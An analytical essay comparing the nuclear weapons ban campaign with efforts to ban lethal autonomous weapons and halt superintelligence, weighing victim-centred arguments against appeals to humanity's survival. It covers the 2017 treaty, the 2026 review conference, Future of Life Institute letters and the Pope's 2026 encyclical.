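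In the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, the signatories wrote as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt" and promised to avoid any word that might appeal to one group more than another. They relied on expert opinion, reporting that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". Samuel Marks made a similar observation about Anthropic's senior staff in 2026.

The signatories also noticed the weakness of this kind of appeal. The word "mankind", they wrote, feels "vague and abstract", and people can hardly imagine that they and their grandchildren are in danger. A disarmament campaigner today would respond by introducing a bombing survivor. The manifesto mentions Hiroshima only to show how much bigger the new bombs were. Its only individual victims are Japanese fishermen caught in the fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954. It leaves out the people burned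 by the same fallout on Rongelap, another atoll in the Marshall Islands, although Marshallese petitioners had complained to the United Nations more than a year before the manifesto came out.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto urged governments to give up war altogether. It supported an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons, but predicted that both sides would start making hydrogen bombs again as soon as fighting began. No treaty was going to satisfy the demand to end war, but the manifesto did lead to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the cold war met from 1957. The conferences helped prepare the partial test ban of 1963. Public support for that ban owed a lot to a more personal fear, because researchers were finding radioactive strontium from the tests in children's milk teeth.

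### Whose Hiroshima?

The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* praises the manifesto's "species consciousness" as perceptive. The cultural historian Lisa Yoneyama has written about what this outlook can hide. In *Hiroshima Traces* (1999), she used the term "nuclear universalism" for the belief that people should remember the bombing of Hiroshima from the standpoint of humanity as a whole, whatever their nation or history.

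One example is the inscription on the cenotaph in Hiroshima's Peace Memorial Park, which tells the dead to rest in peace because the error will not be repeated. The Japanese sentence has no stated subject, so it doesn't settle whose error it was. According to the city, all humanity is speaking. In *Rethinking “Peace” of Hiroshima*, Kwon Heok-Tae follows the long argument over the missing subject and relates it to three other things that were overlooked: American responsibility for the bomb, Japan's war of aggression, and its colonial rule of Korea.

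Tens of thousands of Koreans were living in Hiroshima in August 1945, some of them conscripted labourers. The inscription on their monument gives the number of Korean dead as 20,000, though other estimates are lower. Koreans in Japan built the monument outside the Peace Memorial Park in 1970, and the city moved it inside only in 1999. The neglect also cost Korean survivors money. Under a 1974 directive, the Japanese government stopped paying allowances to survivors who left the country. This excluded people who had gone home to Korea, until one of them, Kwak Kwi-hoon, won a court case in 2002.

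This history supports the charge that talk about humanity erased some victims, but such talk was not the only cause. Kramer, in *An Atomic Age Unleashed*, points to official records that neglected colonial subjects and to commemorations that treated the bombings as a specifically Japanese experience. Commemorations that included all humanity would have included Koreans. Japan seems instead to have spoken for humanity because it thought of itself as the only victim. Kwon argues that the phrase "the only A-bombed nation" was partly a reaction to the discovery of Korean survivors.

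Koreans in Japan challenged their exclusion in the 1960s and 1970s, often by telling their life stories. When the Japanese survivors' organisation Nihon Hidankyo received the Nobel Peace Prize in December 2024, Terumi Tanaka in his speech mentioned Korean survivors, two of whom had come to Norway with the delegation. But Nakamura (2026), in *Japan and the Blind Spot Around Nuclear Racism*, still finds only limited recognition in Japan that the bombings were an act of racism or colonialism.

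### Survivors and famine studies

By 2010 many governments were losing patience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which the recognised nuclear powers had promised to negotiate disarmament. Norway, Mexico and Austria responded by holding three conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people. *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (Brown, 2026) explains that the organisers wanted the bomb to be discussed as a humanitarian and human rights problem, not only as an instrument of security. Attendance grew from 127 states in Oslo in March 2013 to 146 in Nayarit in February 2014 and 158 in Vienna that December.

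In Oslo, the Norwegian chair concluded that probably no government or international body could cope with the aftermath of a nuclear explosion. Delegates also heard how climate scientists had modelled a war in which India and Pakistan dropped a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs on each other's cities. In the model, smoke from the fires rises into the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight and reduces harvests around the world for about a decade. Ira Helfand, an American doctor from International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), calculated that a billion people could starve, and raised the figure to two billion in late 2013 after adding China.

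Most of Helfand's first billion already had too little to eat. So the studies described a danger to everyone's food supply and identified who would probably die first. Critics say warnings about AI fail to identify the likely first victims. The studies also gave a government in Kenya or Peru a selfish reason to care about a war on another continent.

Scientists still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to affect the climate. A team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, modelled the same war in 2018 and found that much less soot would reach that height. In 2022 researchers led by Lili Xia estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. About three billion would still survive, so the research supports fear of an enormous catastrophe better than fear of extinction.

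The organisers put survivors of nuclear explosions on the same programmes. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima, spoke in Nayarit. In Vienna, delegates also heard from Sue Coleman-Haseldine, a Kokatha woman from South Australia, where Britain tested its bombs, and Michelle Thomas, who grew up in Utah downwind of the American tests in Nevada. These speakers addressed the concern of the manifesto's signatories that the danger felt vague and abstract. A survivor of one explosion can't say what a hundred would do to the rice harvest, but people who have heard Thurlow are unlikely to find the subject abstract.

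The Mexican chair ended the Nayarit meeting by calling for a binding treaty. Austria then pledged to work to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, a pledge that 127 governments eventually endorsed. The United States and Britain first joined the meetings in Vienna, where both said they opposed a ban. Two years later the General Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to open negotiations. UNODA records that these took place in New York in March, June and July 2017. Delegates could decide by vote, and the nuclear powers stayed away. On 7 July, 122 governments voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

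### The treaty's text

The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) first states in its preamble that the risks of nuclear weapons "concern the security of all humanity" and that their consequences "pose grave implications for human survival", as well as for food security and the health of future generations. In the same passage, it notes that the weapons harm women and girls disproportionately, partly because of radiation.

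The preamble then cites the "unacceptable suffering" of the hibakusha, the Japanese word for survivors of the atomic bombings, and of people affected by nuclear tests. The next paragraph, which was added late, recognises that nuclear weapons activities have had a disproportionate impact on Indigenous peoples. The Japan Times (2017) reported in June, with about two weeks of talks left, that a revised draft kept the reference to the hibakusha and added Indigenous people, including Aboriginal Australians and Pacific Islanders. This drafting history counts against the erasure charge, because the list of particular victims got longer in a text that was also about human survival.

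Governments also credited the hibakusha, alongside the Red Cross, religious leaders and academics, with working to eliminate nuclear weapons. The preamble of the mine ban had given landmine survivors no such credit.

Article 6 requires each member to assist victims of nuclear weapons use or testing who are "under its jurisdiction", with much the same care and support as the cluster munitions treaty requires. Each member must also take steps to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 requires other members to help if they are "in a position to do so", an escape clause that also appears in the 1997 landmine treaty.

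Under Article 7, a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to assist affected members. This is stronger than the cluster munitions treaty, which only "strongly encouraged" countries that had used those weapons to help. But no country that has used or tested nuclear weapons has joined the ban, so the clause currently applies to nobody.

The words "under its jurisdiction" create another problem, because many of the people in the preamble live in countries that have not joined the treaty, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada. Karina Lester, a Yankunytjatjara Anangu woman in Australia, is a second-generation survivor. She told Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) that the British tests of 1953 blinded her late father, Yami, and that the family still feels the effects. Thurlow lives in Canada. These survivors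 helped win a treaty that does not require any country to help them. Japan does care for bomb survivors, but under its own laws, which are older than the treaty.

Even Article 6 leaves some people out. *Co-Conjuration* (Yoneyama, 2023) connects Hiroshima with the Sahtu Dene of Great Bear Lake in northern Canada, whose men carried uranium ore for the first American bombs. The preamble's phrase "nuclear-weapon activities" is broad enough to include mining, but Article 6 covers only use and testing, so a Dene family would have no claim under it even if Canada joined the treaty.

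Among the treaty's members, the duty to help victims falls first on the country where they live. Kazakhstan has to care for people harmed by Soviet tests, and Kiribati for those harmed by British and American ones. The ICRC's *The Obligation to Assist Victims and Remediate the Environment* places these duties "within a framework of shared responsibility", and Article 6 leaves the legal obligations of other states intact. But responsibility is hard to share when the states that exploded the bombs don't take part.

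### What survivors have received

According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to assist victims and remediate affected territory*, most communities harmed by nuclear weapons have so far received inadequate support. Kazakhstan and New Zealand reported in 2023 on the harm to their people and land and on their plans for dealing with it, and Fiji said it would do the same.

Brown read the documents that members produced after the treaty entered into force in January 2021, and found that members had turned duties into suggestions. They "encouraged" one another to act and listed measures that a plan "could include". In 2025 they agreed to look into a trust fund for victims, and to set it up at their first review conference if feasible. Brown expected the conference to show whether members would keep delaying help for people harmed decades ago.

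The conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The members deferred the fund again but agreed on a UN-managed programme to match affected communities with offers of money from governments and others, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they left long-term finance unresolved. The programme depends on these offers, so it may not have much money to pass on while the countries with the most responsibility are absent.

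### Who has joined

The treaty has 75 members, and 26 more countries have signed but not ratified it. Together they are a majority of the world's states, as the president of the General Assembly pointed out in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Another 46 countries sent observers to the review conference.

Growth has slowed, though. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* counted 74 ratifications in September 2025, so the treaty gained one full member in the next fourteen months. More than a third of the 122 governments that voted for the text have not ratified it. The mine ban got 122 signatures when it opened for signature, and even after the recent departures it has more than twice as many members as the nuclear ban.

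None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, and all nine boycotted the negotiations. The countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection have also stayed out, including all of NATO. The alliance declared in 2017 that the treaty was "at odds with existing non-proliferation and disarmament architecture". Norway, which had hosted the first humanitarian conference, did not join, and neither did the Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations. The Dutch parliament had pushed the government into attending, partly in response to a citizens' petition, but could not make it vote for the treaty.

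### Did the combination widen support?

The conferences are the best evidence that combining the two arguments worked. Thirty-one more states came to Vienna than to Oslo, and governments that had argued about disarmament for decades without result produced a treaty within three years. The ICRC credits scientific evidence together with humanitarian and legal considerations. It is hard to know how much the famine studies and the hibakusha each contributed, but they clearly didn't weaken each other, since the same governments listened to both and put both into the treaty.

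Supporting the treaty required little of most of the 122 countries, however, because they had already renounced nuclear weapons in regional treaties covering Latin America, Africa, South-East Asia and much of the Pacific. Many members of the mine ban had stockpiles to destroy, but no country has dismantled a warhead under the nuclear treaty. South Africa, whose ambassador presided over the review conference, once had a few bombs but got rid of them long before the treaty existed.

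The nuclear powers don't dispute how bad a nuclear war would be. In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They conclude that they need nuclear weapons to deter one. In their closing declaration, quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), the treaty's members called this reasoning a "fallacy" and described the weapons as a threat "to the security of every state". Both sides agree that a nuclear war could kill everyone, but this has not brought them closer to agreeing on how to prevent one. Survivors like Thurlow can't settle that question either, because knowing what the bomb did to Hiroshima doesn't tell them whether fear of retaliation has prevented another attack since.

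The world still has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the number is expected to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving them without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The ban hasn't prevented this, though campaigners can hardly be blamed, given the war in Ukraine and the rivalry between the United States and China. Kati Juva, a neurologist from Finland, represented IPPNW at the review conference (IPPNW, 2026). Her country joined NATO in 2023 and has since left the mine ban.

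A warning that nuclear weapons threaten all humanity can occasionally influence a nuclear power. Gorbachev said years later that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him and his colleagues. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths from its 1986 peak of about 70,000 warheads. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy and wanted to spend less on weapons. As with Karzai and cluster munitions, the argument probably worked best on a leader who had other reasons to accept it.

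The treaty's supporters now claim some influence on the nuclear powers. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans a week before the conference ended, and that France had just expanded its compensation law for test victims. She suggested that both governments knew the issue would come up in New York. British veterans had been campaigning for decades, so the conference may have affected only the timing. If Parke is right, though, the treaty has done more to get nuclear powers to help their victims than to get them to disarm. That would fit the mine ban, where survivors' influence was also clearest in the clauses on assistance.

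### Where the comparison with AI fails

On the first day of the review conference, Thurlow described how her sister Ayako and Ayako's four-year-old child begged for water until they died. The weapon that killed them was a small version of the weapons that could cause a global famine. Her testimony is therefore relevant both to the harm to individual victims and to the threat to humanity, and abolishing nuclear weapons would address the two together.

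Both arguments against nuclear weapons were about the same weapon, but the two arguments about AI concern different systems. The people wounded by the drone in Zaporizhzhia could tell us a lot about what such weapons do to a city, but their injuries are not evidence of whether a superintelligent system would resist its makers. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover that system, and limits on the most advanced models might not cover the drone. Campaigners who want to combine the arguments need at least two demands and a coalition that can agree on both.

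Nuclear weapons also had victims before anyone campaigned to ban them. Hundreds of thousands of people survived Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nobody disputes what hit them. Victims of nuclear tests have a harder time showing what harmed them, because a doctor usually can't prove that a particular cancer came from fallout. Someone injured by a drone that may or may not have had a pilot faces a similar problem. The United States dealt with this problem for test victims in a 1990 law that pays people who lived in certain areas downwind of the Nevada tests and later developed certain diseases, without making them prove the cause. A treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same approach.

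Governments might also have to give up more to join a treaty on AI. Most could renounce nuclear weapons without giving up anything they had or wanted, but the West African governments that met in Freetown want AI for their economies. They could accept a ban on certain weapons fairly easily, but limits on the most capable models would be a harder choice, especially if the countries that already have such models stayed out of the treaty, as the nuclear powers have stayed out of the nuclear ban.

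In their declaration of 4 December, the treaty's members warned that AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons and detect attacks could increase the danger. They called on nuclear-armed states to keep the weapons under human control, but none of the nine had sent a delegation. If AI helped to start a nuclear war, it would cause the kinds of injuries that the hibakusha have been describing since 1945. Unlike with most risks from AI, survivors can already testify to the harm.

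## Can warnings about all humanity widen the coalition, and what can it agree on?

A campaign built on victims relies on most of its supporters caring about strangers, because few people who live far from any war expect a drone to attack them. A warning that AI endangers everyone gives these people a reason of their own to act, even if they don't admire the UN or share the campaigners' politics. That reason may also outlast sympathy, because people go on wanting themselves and their children to survive. Message tests suggest that few people feel this fear as strongly as the argument assumes, but a campaign doesn't need to persuade everyone.

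The same reasoning applies to powerful states. The United States could refuse to join the mine ban knowing that mines mostly injured people in other countries, but it couldn't expect to escape a nuclear war that began when two armies' machines misread each other's actions. The best precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the UN eventually joined, and the treaty's members later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. Ronald Reagan supported the treaty even though he disliked environmental rules. He had recently had skin cancer on his nose. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for those chemicals, whereas armies have no good substitute for a drone that keeps flying when the enemy jams its radio.

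The easiest way to widen a coalition is to collect more signatures, since signing takes a minute. Recruiting new kinds of members is more valuable, because a minister who ignores peace activists may listen to a general or a bishop. Campaigners won the mine ban by lobbying together for years with shared demands, and a long list of signatures doesn't guarantee that kind of lasting work.

### The researchers' letter of 2015

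AI researchers launched the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July. They predicted that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, the rest would follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Armed drones need no uranium, so armies could mass-produce them and some would reach the black market, where the researchers expected the buyers to include terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

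They didn't mention extinction. They described a danger that would spread to every country and identified some of the people it would kill, so the letter draws on both ways of arguing. They also had a professional motive. They wrote that most chemists want nothing to do with chemical weapons, and that most AI researchers likewise didn't want others to tarnish their field and turn the public against it.

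Some 1,500 researchers signed the letter within about a week, and its famous signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Noam Chomsky, according to Asaro in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* now lists 34,378 signatures, slightly more than the 31,810 for the Institute's much better-known letter of March 2023, which asked companies to pause work on the most powerful AI. In 2015, Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* criticized the letter as breezy and "more Facebook post than rallying cry".

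The signatories' expertise mattered more than their number, because officials could no longer treat the weapons as a fantasy of lawyers and activists once so many people who built AI were worried about them. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who had helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, saw the opportunity and wrote about the weapons in Scientific American. He repeated the humanitarian case that Human Rights Watch had made in 2012 and added the researchers' warning about global stability.

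Some joint work followed. In 2017 Stuart Russell and the Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones use face recognition to kill American senators and student activists. The campaign against the weapons hosted a screening for diplomats in Geneva. The campaign had lacked victims to point to, and the film showed fictional ones whom a Western audience could easily imagine being. Critics who make the erasure charge could fairly object that this audience would pay attention only when the danger was shown in a lecture hall instead of Waziristan.

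The Institute got far fewer signatures when it asked people to commit to more. Its 2018 pledge not to take part in making or using lethal autonomous weapons has 5,218 signatories, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the blog post that accompanied Google's decision to drop its promise not to build AI for weapons. This doesn't break the pledge, because Google can work for armies without making autonomous weapons, but it is a reason not to expect too much from signatures.

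### Why people worried about extinction might oppose the weapons

The Institute also tried to persuade its own allies. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money, thought autonomous weapons were a problem for others to work on. The Institute responded in November 2020 with *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*.

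Part of the Institute's case is that governments could use autonomous weapons to practise for the problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. To avoid an arms race in either, rivals would have to trust each other, keep control of software they can't fully predict, and decide who answers for its mistakes. The Institute thought governments could practise on autonomous weapons because the weapons are unpopular and, in 2020, few companies made money from the kinds a treaty might ban. Jones (2020), in *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, added that if governments can't prevent this arms race, it is nearly impossible to see how they would avoid a reckless one towards AGI. If that is right, the weak agreement in Geneva in November 2026 is bad news about AGI as well.

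A sceptical reader replied that a ban would be poor preparation for AGI, because the world will need to learn how to develop it responsibly rather than forbid it. The Institute answered that the useful experience comes from agreeing on which decisions people should never hand to machines.

The Institute also argued that swarms of small drones could become weapons of mass destruction. It supposed that a factory could make each drone for $100. If half of them killed someone and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the drones would leave a city standing and could target a single ethnic group, which the Institute thought made their use more likely. People worried about catastrophe and people worried about victims both warn of this kind of attack.

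The sceptic doubted the price, arguing that drones that cheap could fly only about 100 metres. The sceptic also argued that people would run indoors, and that nobody seemed to be building such a weapon three years after the film. The war in Ukraine has weakened the last objection but not the one about price. The computer module that investigators found in the drone in Zaporizhzhia costs a few hundred dollars, more than the Institute allowed for the whole weapon, and the drone still failed to get round a building.

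The Institute's most important argument concerns escalation. Armies want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit predictability. Each side therefore has a reason to make its machines less predictable and quicker to react, until nobody can step in. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* cites a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, in which the speed of such systems led to unintended escalation.

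The Institute compared the soldiers' lives that machines could save with the lives that would be lost if machines made nuclear war more likely. Suppose a war would kill *D* soldiers, and sending machines instead would save them all but raise the chance of a nuclear war by *p*. If a nuclear war would kill *N* people, sending machines would cause more deaths than it prevents, on average, whenever *p* × *N* is greater than *D*. With 50,000 soldiers and a billion nuclear deaths, the threshold for *p* is one in 20,000. The Institute cited estimates that the chance of nuclear war over the next few decades is between 0.5% and 20%. If autonomous weapons made that chance a tenth higher, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 150 million.

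By the sceptic's numbers, wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save roughly 650,000 lives in three decades, more than the low end of the Institute's range. The sceptic also thought that leaders would be slower to escalate if the early losses were machines. The comparison depends almost entirely on *p*, which nobody has measured, and one wargame suggests only that it could be above zero.

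### A biological weapons treaty or a mine ban?

When the sceptic asked what the mine ban had taught anyone about AGI, the Institute called it the wrong comparison and said the Biological Weapons Convention was a better one. Docherty counts that convention among the older treaties, which were written mainly for states' own security. So the two groups could ask for a ban on the same drone but have quite different treaties in mind.

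The older model does give powerful states a selfish reason to join. Richard Nixon renounced America's biological weapons in 1969. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged the government to do so, argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained nothing by pioneering a cheap way to kill millions that poorer enemies could copy. The same argument could apply to swarms. But the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, because the treaty had no inspectors. Jones considers the convention worthwhile even without enforcement.

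So far the argument from self-interest has not persuaded the United States or Russia, which both voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. Fear of a shared catastrophe led to a narrower agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI control of nuclear weapons was the military use of AI that most obviously threatened both countries. The agreement is not legally binding and does nothing to protect people from drone attacks.

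### Two statements from the autumn of 2025

On 22 September 2025 the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including former presidents and Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The organisers listed lethal autonomous weapons among the possible red lines. Their text warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, violations of human rights and a loss of meaningful human control, but does not contain the word "extinction".

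After some hesitation, the organisers deliberately left out the word "extinction". They believed that a message centred on it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Early trials with signatories also suggested that officials and the public found loss of control a more concrete idea. The organisers reasoned that most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, could happen only after control failed, so the call could address the danger without naming it. One supporter had noticed that officials who already knew a little about extinction risk often became more sceptical, because experts disagree about how likely it is and when it might happen.

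These organisers take extinction seriously and badly wanted signatures, so their decision to leave the word out is good evidence that it can narrow a coalition. The decision was still a judgement, because nobody circulated a version with the word to see who would refuse to sign. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the call sought.

The Future of Life Institute published a very different statement on 22 October 2025. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that more than 700 people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry, the singer will.i.am and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. The number of signatories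 later passed 100,000.

This is the best evidence that universal stakes bring in new kinds of members. It is hard to imagine Bannon and Rice jointly supporting a campaign against landmines. But the statement lists extinction last, after the loss of livelihoods, freedom, dignity and control over one's life, and threats to national security. Bannon could have signed out of concern for workers and Rice out of concern for national security. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed both this statement and the call for red lines, so mentioning extinction as one concern among several evidently doesn't put off every former leader.

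The signatories had to agree on only one prohibition. The statement doesn't mention weapons or people AI has already harmed. No government has adopted the prohibition, and a coalition this mixed might not survive an attempt to write it into law.

### The Pope's encyclical

Paolo Benanti, the Vatican's expert on AI, endorsed the superintelligence statement. Seven months later, on 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative letters a pope can write. A photograph in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) shows Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, at the presentation.

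Pope Leo's argument about war starts from an objection to treating a person as a means or as a thing to process. This is close to the campaigners' argument about dignity, and it would apply to a single death. According to Owuamanam, Leo also warns that leaders who let machines decide when to use force destroy the basis for justifying a war, and that the church must rethink its just war teaching.

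Leo also worries about control. The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026) reports that he had listened to industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons that nobody could effectively govern. Leo said these conversations had led to the conviction that AI "needs to be disarmed". The Vatican had already connected the two concerns in its January 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova*, which condemned weapons without human control and took seriously some researchers' fear that they could threaten humanity's survival.

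In the encyclical, disarming AI means freeing it from military competition and returning it to "the plurality of human cultures and ways of life". Leo also asks whose values AI should follow, as Owuamanam did. So Leo speaks for humanity while insisting that a few people must not define it. This answers the erasure charge better than either of the 2025 statements does.

The Inquirer compares Pope Leo's encyclical with the one Pope Francis wrote on climate change in 2015. Nan Li and colleagues studied American opinion before and after Francis's encyclical appeared and found no broad rise in concern about the climate. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it tended to trust the Pope less on the subject. These findings should lower expectations for Leo's encyclical, though it may do better because AI does not yet divide Americans by party as climate change does.

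It is also too early to credit Leo with changing any government's position on weapons. The Holy See, a member of the CCW, had wanted a ban for more than a decade. Six of the seven states that led the push for quick negotiations in Geneva in November are historically Catholic, but they supported binding rules before the encyclical.

### Partners in the Harvard guide

Humanitarian campaigners have their own plans for finding allies. In its May 2026 guide, the International Human Rights Clinic recommends working with movements for racial justice, because biased software could make autonomous weapons discriminate, and with environmentalists, because bombing and nuclear tests poison land. It also suggests working with young people, faith leaders, tech workers, academics, businesses and the military. For example, the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons has worked with an Italian bank for several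 years, and Stop Killer Robots took its case to the World Scout Jamboree in 2019.

The guide doesn't name groups that work on the risk of human extinction from AI. Some of their members could join the coalition as academics or tech workers, and it advises campaigners to approach even opponents when they agree on a particular point. Elizabeth Minor of Stop Killer Robots told the Clinic that, because money is short, the movement should consider how to work with a wider range of people.

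The Clinic also accepts that humanitarian arguments alone may not persuade officials. It suggests telling governments that a ban keeps a weapon out of their enemies' hands and makes escalation less likely. These arguments give people who don't expect to be victims a reason to support a ban, even if they don't believe that AI could kill everyone. The researchers of 2015 made a similar argument in their warning about Kalashnikovs.

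### What each argument asks for in law

Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* explains how far the campaign's two bans would go. The ban on weapons without meaningful human control would cover weapons whose users can't limit where and how long the weapons operate. The ban on weapons that target people would apply even when somebody supervises the weapon. Users of the remaining systems would have to understand how the weapon works and the place where they are using it.

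Human Rights Watch wants nearly the same treaty, having helped to design the campaign's version. According to *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, the key elements that the campaign published in November 2019 are a general duty to keep meaningful human control, prohibitions, and rules for the weapons that remain legal. Human Rights Watch again asked for binding law in its 2024 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

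The Future of Life Institute comes from a different tradition, yet it would ban weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable or escape meaningful human control. Like the Red Cross, it would regulate the others. The three organisations could already agree on a short list of demands about weapons, although their arguments for those demands overlap much less.

| Legal demand | Humanitarian argument | Extinction argument | Published demands |
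|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Strong support | Weak support, except for swarms | All three organisations |
| Ban on unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons | Strong support | Strong support | All three organisations |
| Special limits on mass-casualty swarms | Support, though a wider ban would cover them | Some support, because swarms could start larger wars | Future of Life Institute |
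| Halt to superintelligence | Little support | Strong support | Future of Life Institute |
| Help for victims | Strong support | No support | Not among the core demands of any of the three |

A gun tower that fires on anyone who crosses a border would violate human dignity even if it never missed, and Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) calls such weapons fundamentally unacceptable. But one tower poses almost no risk to the human species. Someone worried only about extinction would be more concerned about two drone fleets programmed to attack each other, even though neither targets people.

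Both arguments strongly support a ban on unpredictable weapons. Owuamanam compares them with poison, which the laws of war have long prohibited because, he argues, its users can't foresee or limit whom it kills. People who fear extinction see the same weapons as a small-scale example of AI that its makers can't control. But armies may resist this ban more than any other, if the Institute is right that unpredictability helps a machine win.

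Prohibiting swarms appeals to both groups for different reasons. The Institute said in 2020 that swarms should be "first in line" for prohibition because they invite abuse and give major powers little advantage. The humanitarian organisations don't need a separate rule, since a ban on targeting people would cover a swarm of ten thousand as well as a single drone. A separate limit could do harm if governments accepted it instead of the general ban.

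The case for halting the development of superintelligence rests almost entirely on the extinction argument, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and so has no victims. A humanitarian could still support a halt because a runaway system might kill civilians, but that is the extinction argument on a smaller scale.

The extinction argument gives no reason to pay for victims' prostheses or counselling, because extinction would leave nobody to treat. Oddly, the humanitarian organisations have not made such help a core demand either. When they wrote their lists of demands, the weapons had no known victims, whereas mine survivors had won a clause on such help largely by turning up and insisting on it.

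### What a joint coalition could lose

The clause on victims is missing, and it is the easiest thing to leave out permanently. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise to assist another member if the UN Security Council finds that a violation has put it in danger, but injured people have no claim to anything. A coalition that used this convention as its model could easily finish a treaty without asking who would care for the people wounded in Zaporizhzhia. Campaigners could fix this fairly easily by copying the duties to victims in the cluster munitions treaty, which have already influenced how governments read other treaties.

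A wider coalition would also find it harder to keep the argument about race and empire. Stop Killer Robots calls autonomous weapons tools of colonial power, and the Clinic wants racial justice groups as partners. Those groups might refuse to share a platform with Bannon, or he with them. Organisers who wanted to keep both would be tempted to talk about "humanity" and leave out who is most likely to be killed, as critics who make the erasure charge predict.

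A joint coalition could also fail to limit systems like Lavender, which marks people for officers to approve. In 2020 the Institute set aside AI that helps humans to identify targets, and Jones listed support for human decisions among the acceptable military uses. That was years before the reports from Gaza. But the campaign's own treaty would not clearly cover such systems either, so the coalition might have no member who insisted on limiting them.

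The people who fear extinction would also have to give something up. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the governments that backed a treaty, the campaign's main demand. Their support did not commit them to any limit on the most capable civilian models, which many of them want for their economies. If the Institute insisted on adding limits on superintelligence, it would probably lose the support of some of the 98 states.

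A narrow alliance therefore makes sense, with each group keeping its own campaign and all of them lobbying together for the two bans they agree on. The alliance would be under most strain near the end of a negotiation, when diplomats might offer to outlaw only swarms above a certain size. Jones wrote that the Institute would accept intermediate steps if a full ban proved impossible, and a group worried mainly about mass killing could reasonably take that offer. But such a ban would not have protected the people at the petrol station, since only about six drones flew on Zaporizhzhia that day. Governments have exempted small numbers before, as they did in 2008 for weapons with fewer than ten submunitions.
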